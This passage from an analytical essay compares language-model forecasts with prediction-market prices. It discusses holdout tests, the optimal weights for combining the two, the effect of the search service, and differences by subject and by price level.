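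Tiwari and colleagues kept a separate set of 1,173 questions, dated from 26 February 2026, for a later test. The method improved on the recalibrated existing forecast by 0.0023, close to the 0.0025 in the main test, but the interval ran from −0.0004 to 0.0049. The questions covered 947 events, and Tiwari and colleagues estimate that they needed about 1,800 events to detect an improvement of this size. The test was therefore too small to confirm the total improvement, and it provides even weaker evidence about the part due to platform weights.

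The four language models are also old. Their training data ended in 2023 or mid-2024, and current systems can search for news. Search could give a model more to add, but it could also lead the model to articles traders have already read.

Tao and colleagues' comparison with the market offers some evidence, because its four newer models had search results. On the last forecasts before each event, the average of the four models scored 0.219 and the market scored 0.176. Combining the two scored 0.189 with half the weight on the models and 0.179 with a fifth, so neither combination beat the market. By the identity in the first section, these scores imply a best weight of about −0.1 for the models. Over all forecast dates, the best weight was close to zero. With 144 questions, the standard error is about 0.2, so a small positive weight is still possible. All the questions came from Polymarket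 and Kalshi, another real-money market, and the result fits the very small gain that Tiwari and colleagues found on Polymarket.

The best weight may depend as much on the search tool as on the model. Switching the search service changed Gemini's Brier score by up to 0.043, while the four models differed by 0.027 when they used the same service. A system may therefore need new weights when it changes its search service, even if it keeps the same language model.

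A single weight for all of Tao and colleagues' questions may also hide differences between subjects. On ordinary sports contracts, which made up more than half of the forecasts, the models' Brier scores were within 0.004 of the market's. Almost all of the market's lead came from other questions, such as album sales and awards. By the rule derived above, the models should get a positive weight on the sports contracts if their forecasts there typically differed from the price by more than about 6 percentage points.

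Separate weights could also be based on the market price. In *TimeSeek*, seven of ten language models beat the market when its price was near 50%, but they did much worse when the price was near 0 or 100%. A price of 50% scores 0.25 whatever the outcome, so it is relatively easy to beat. Tiwari and colleagues' flexible methods could already use how far the existing forecast was from 50%, but gained little from it.
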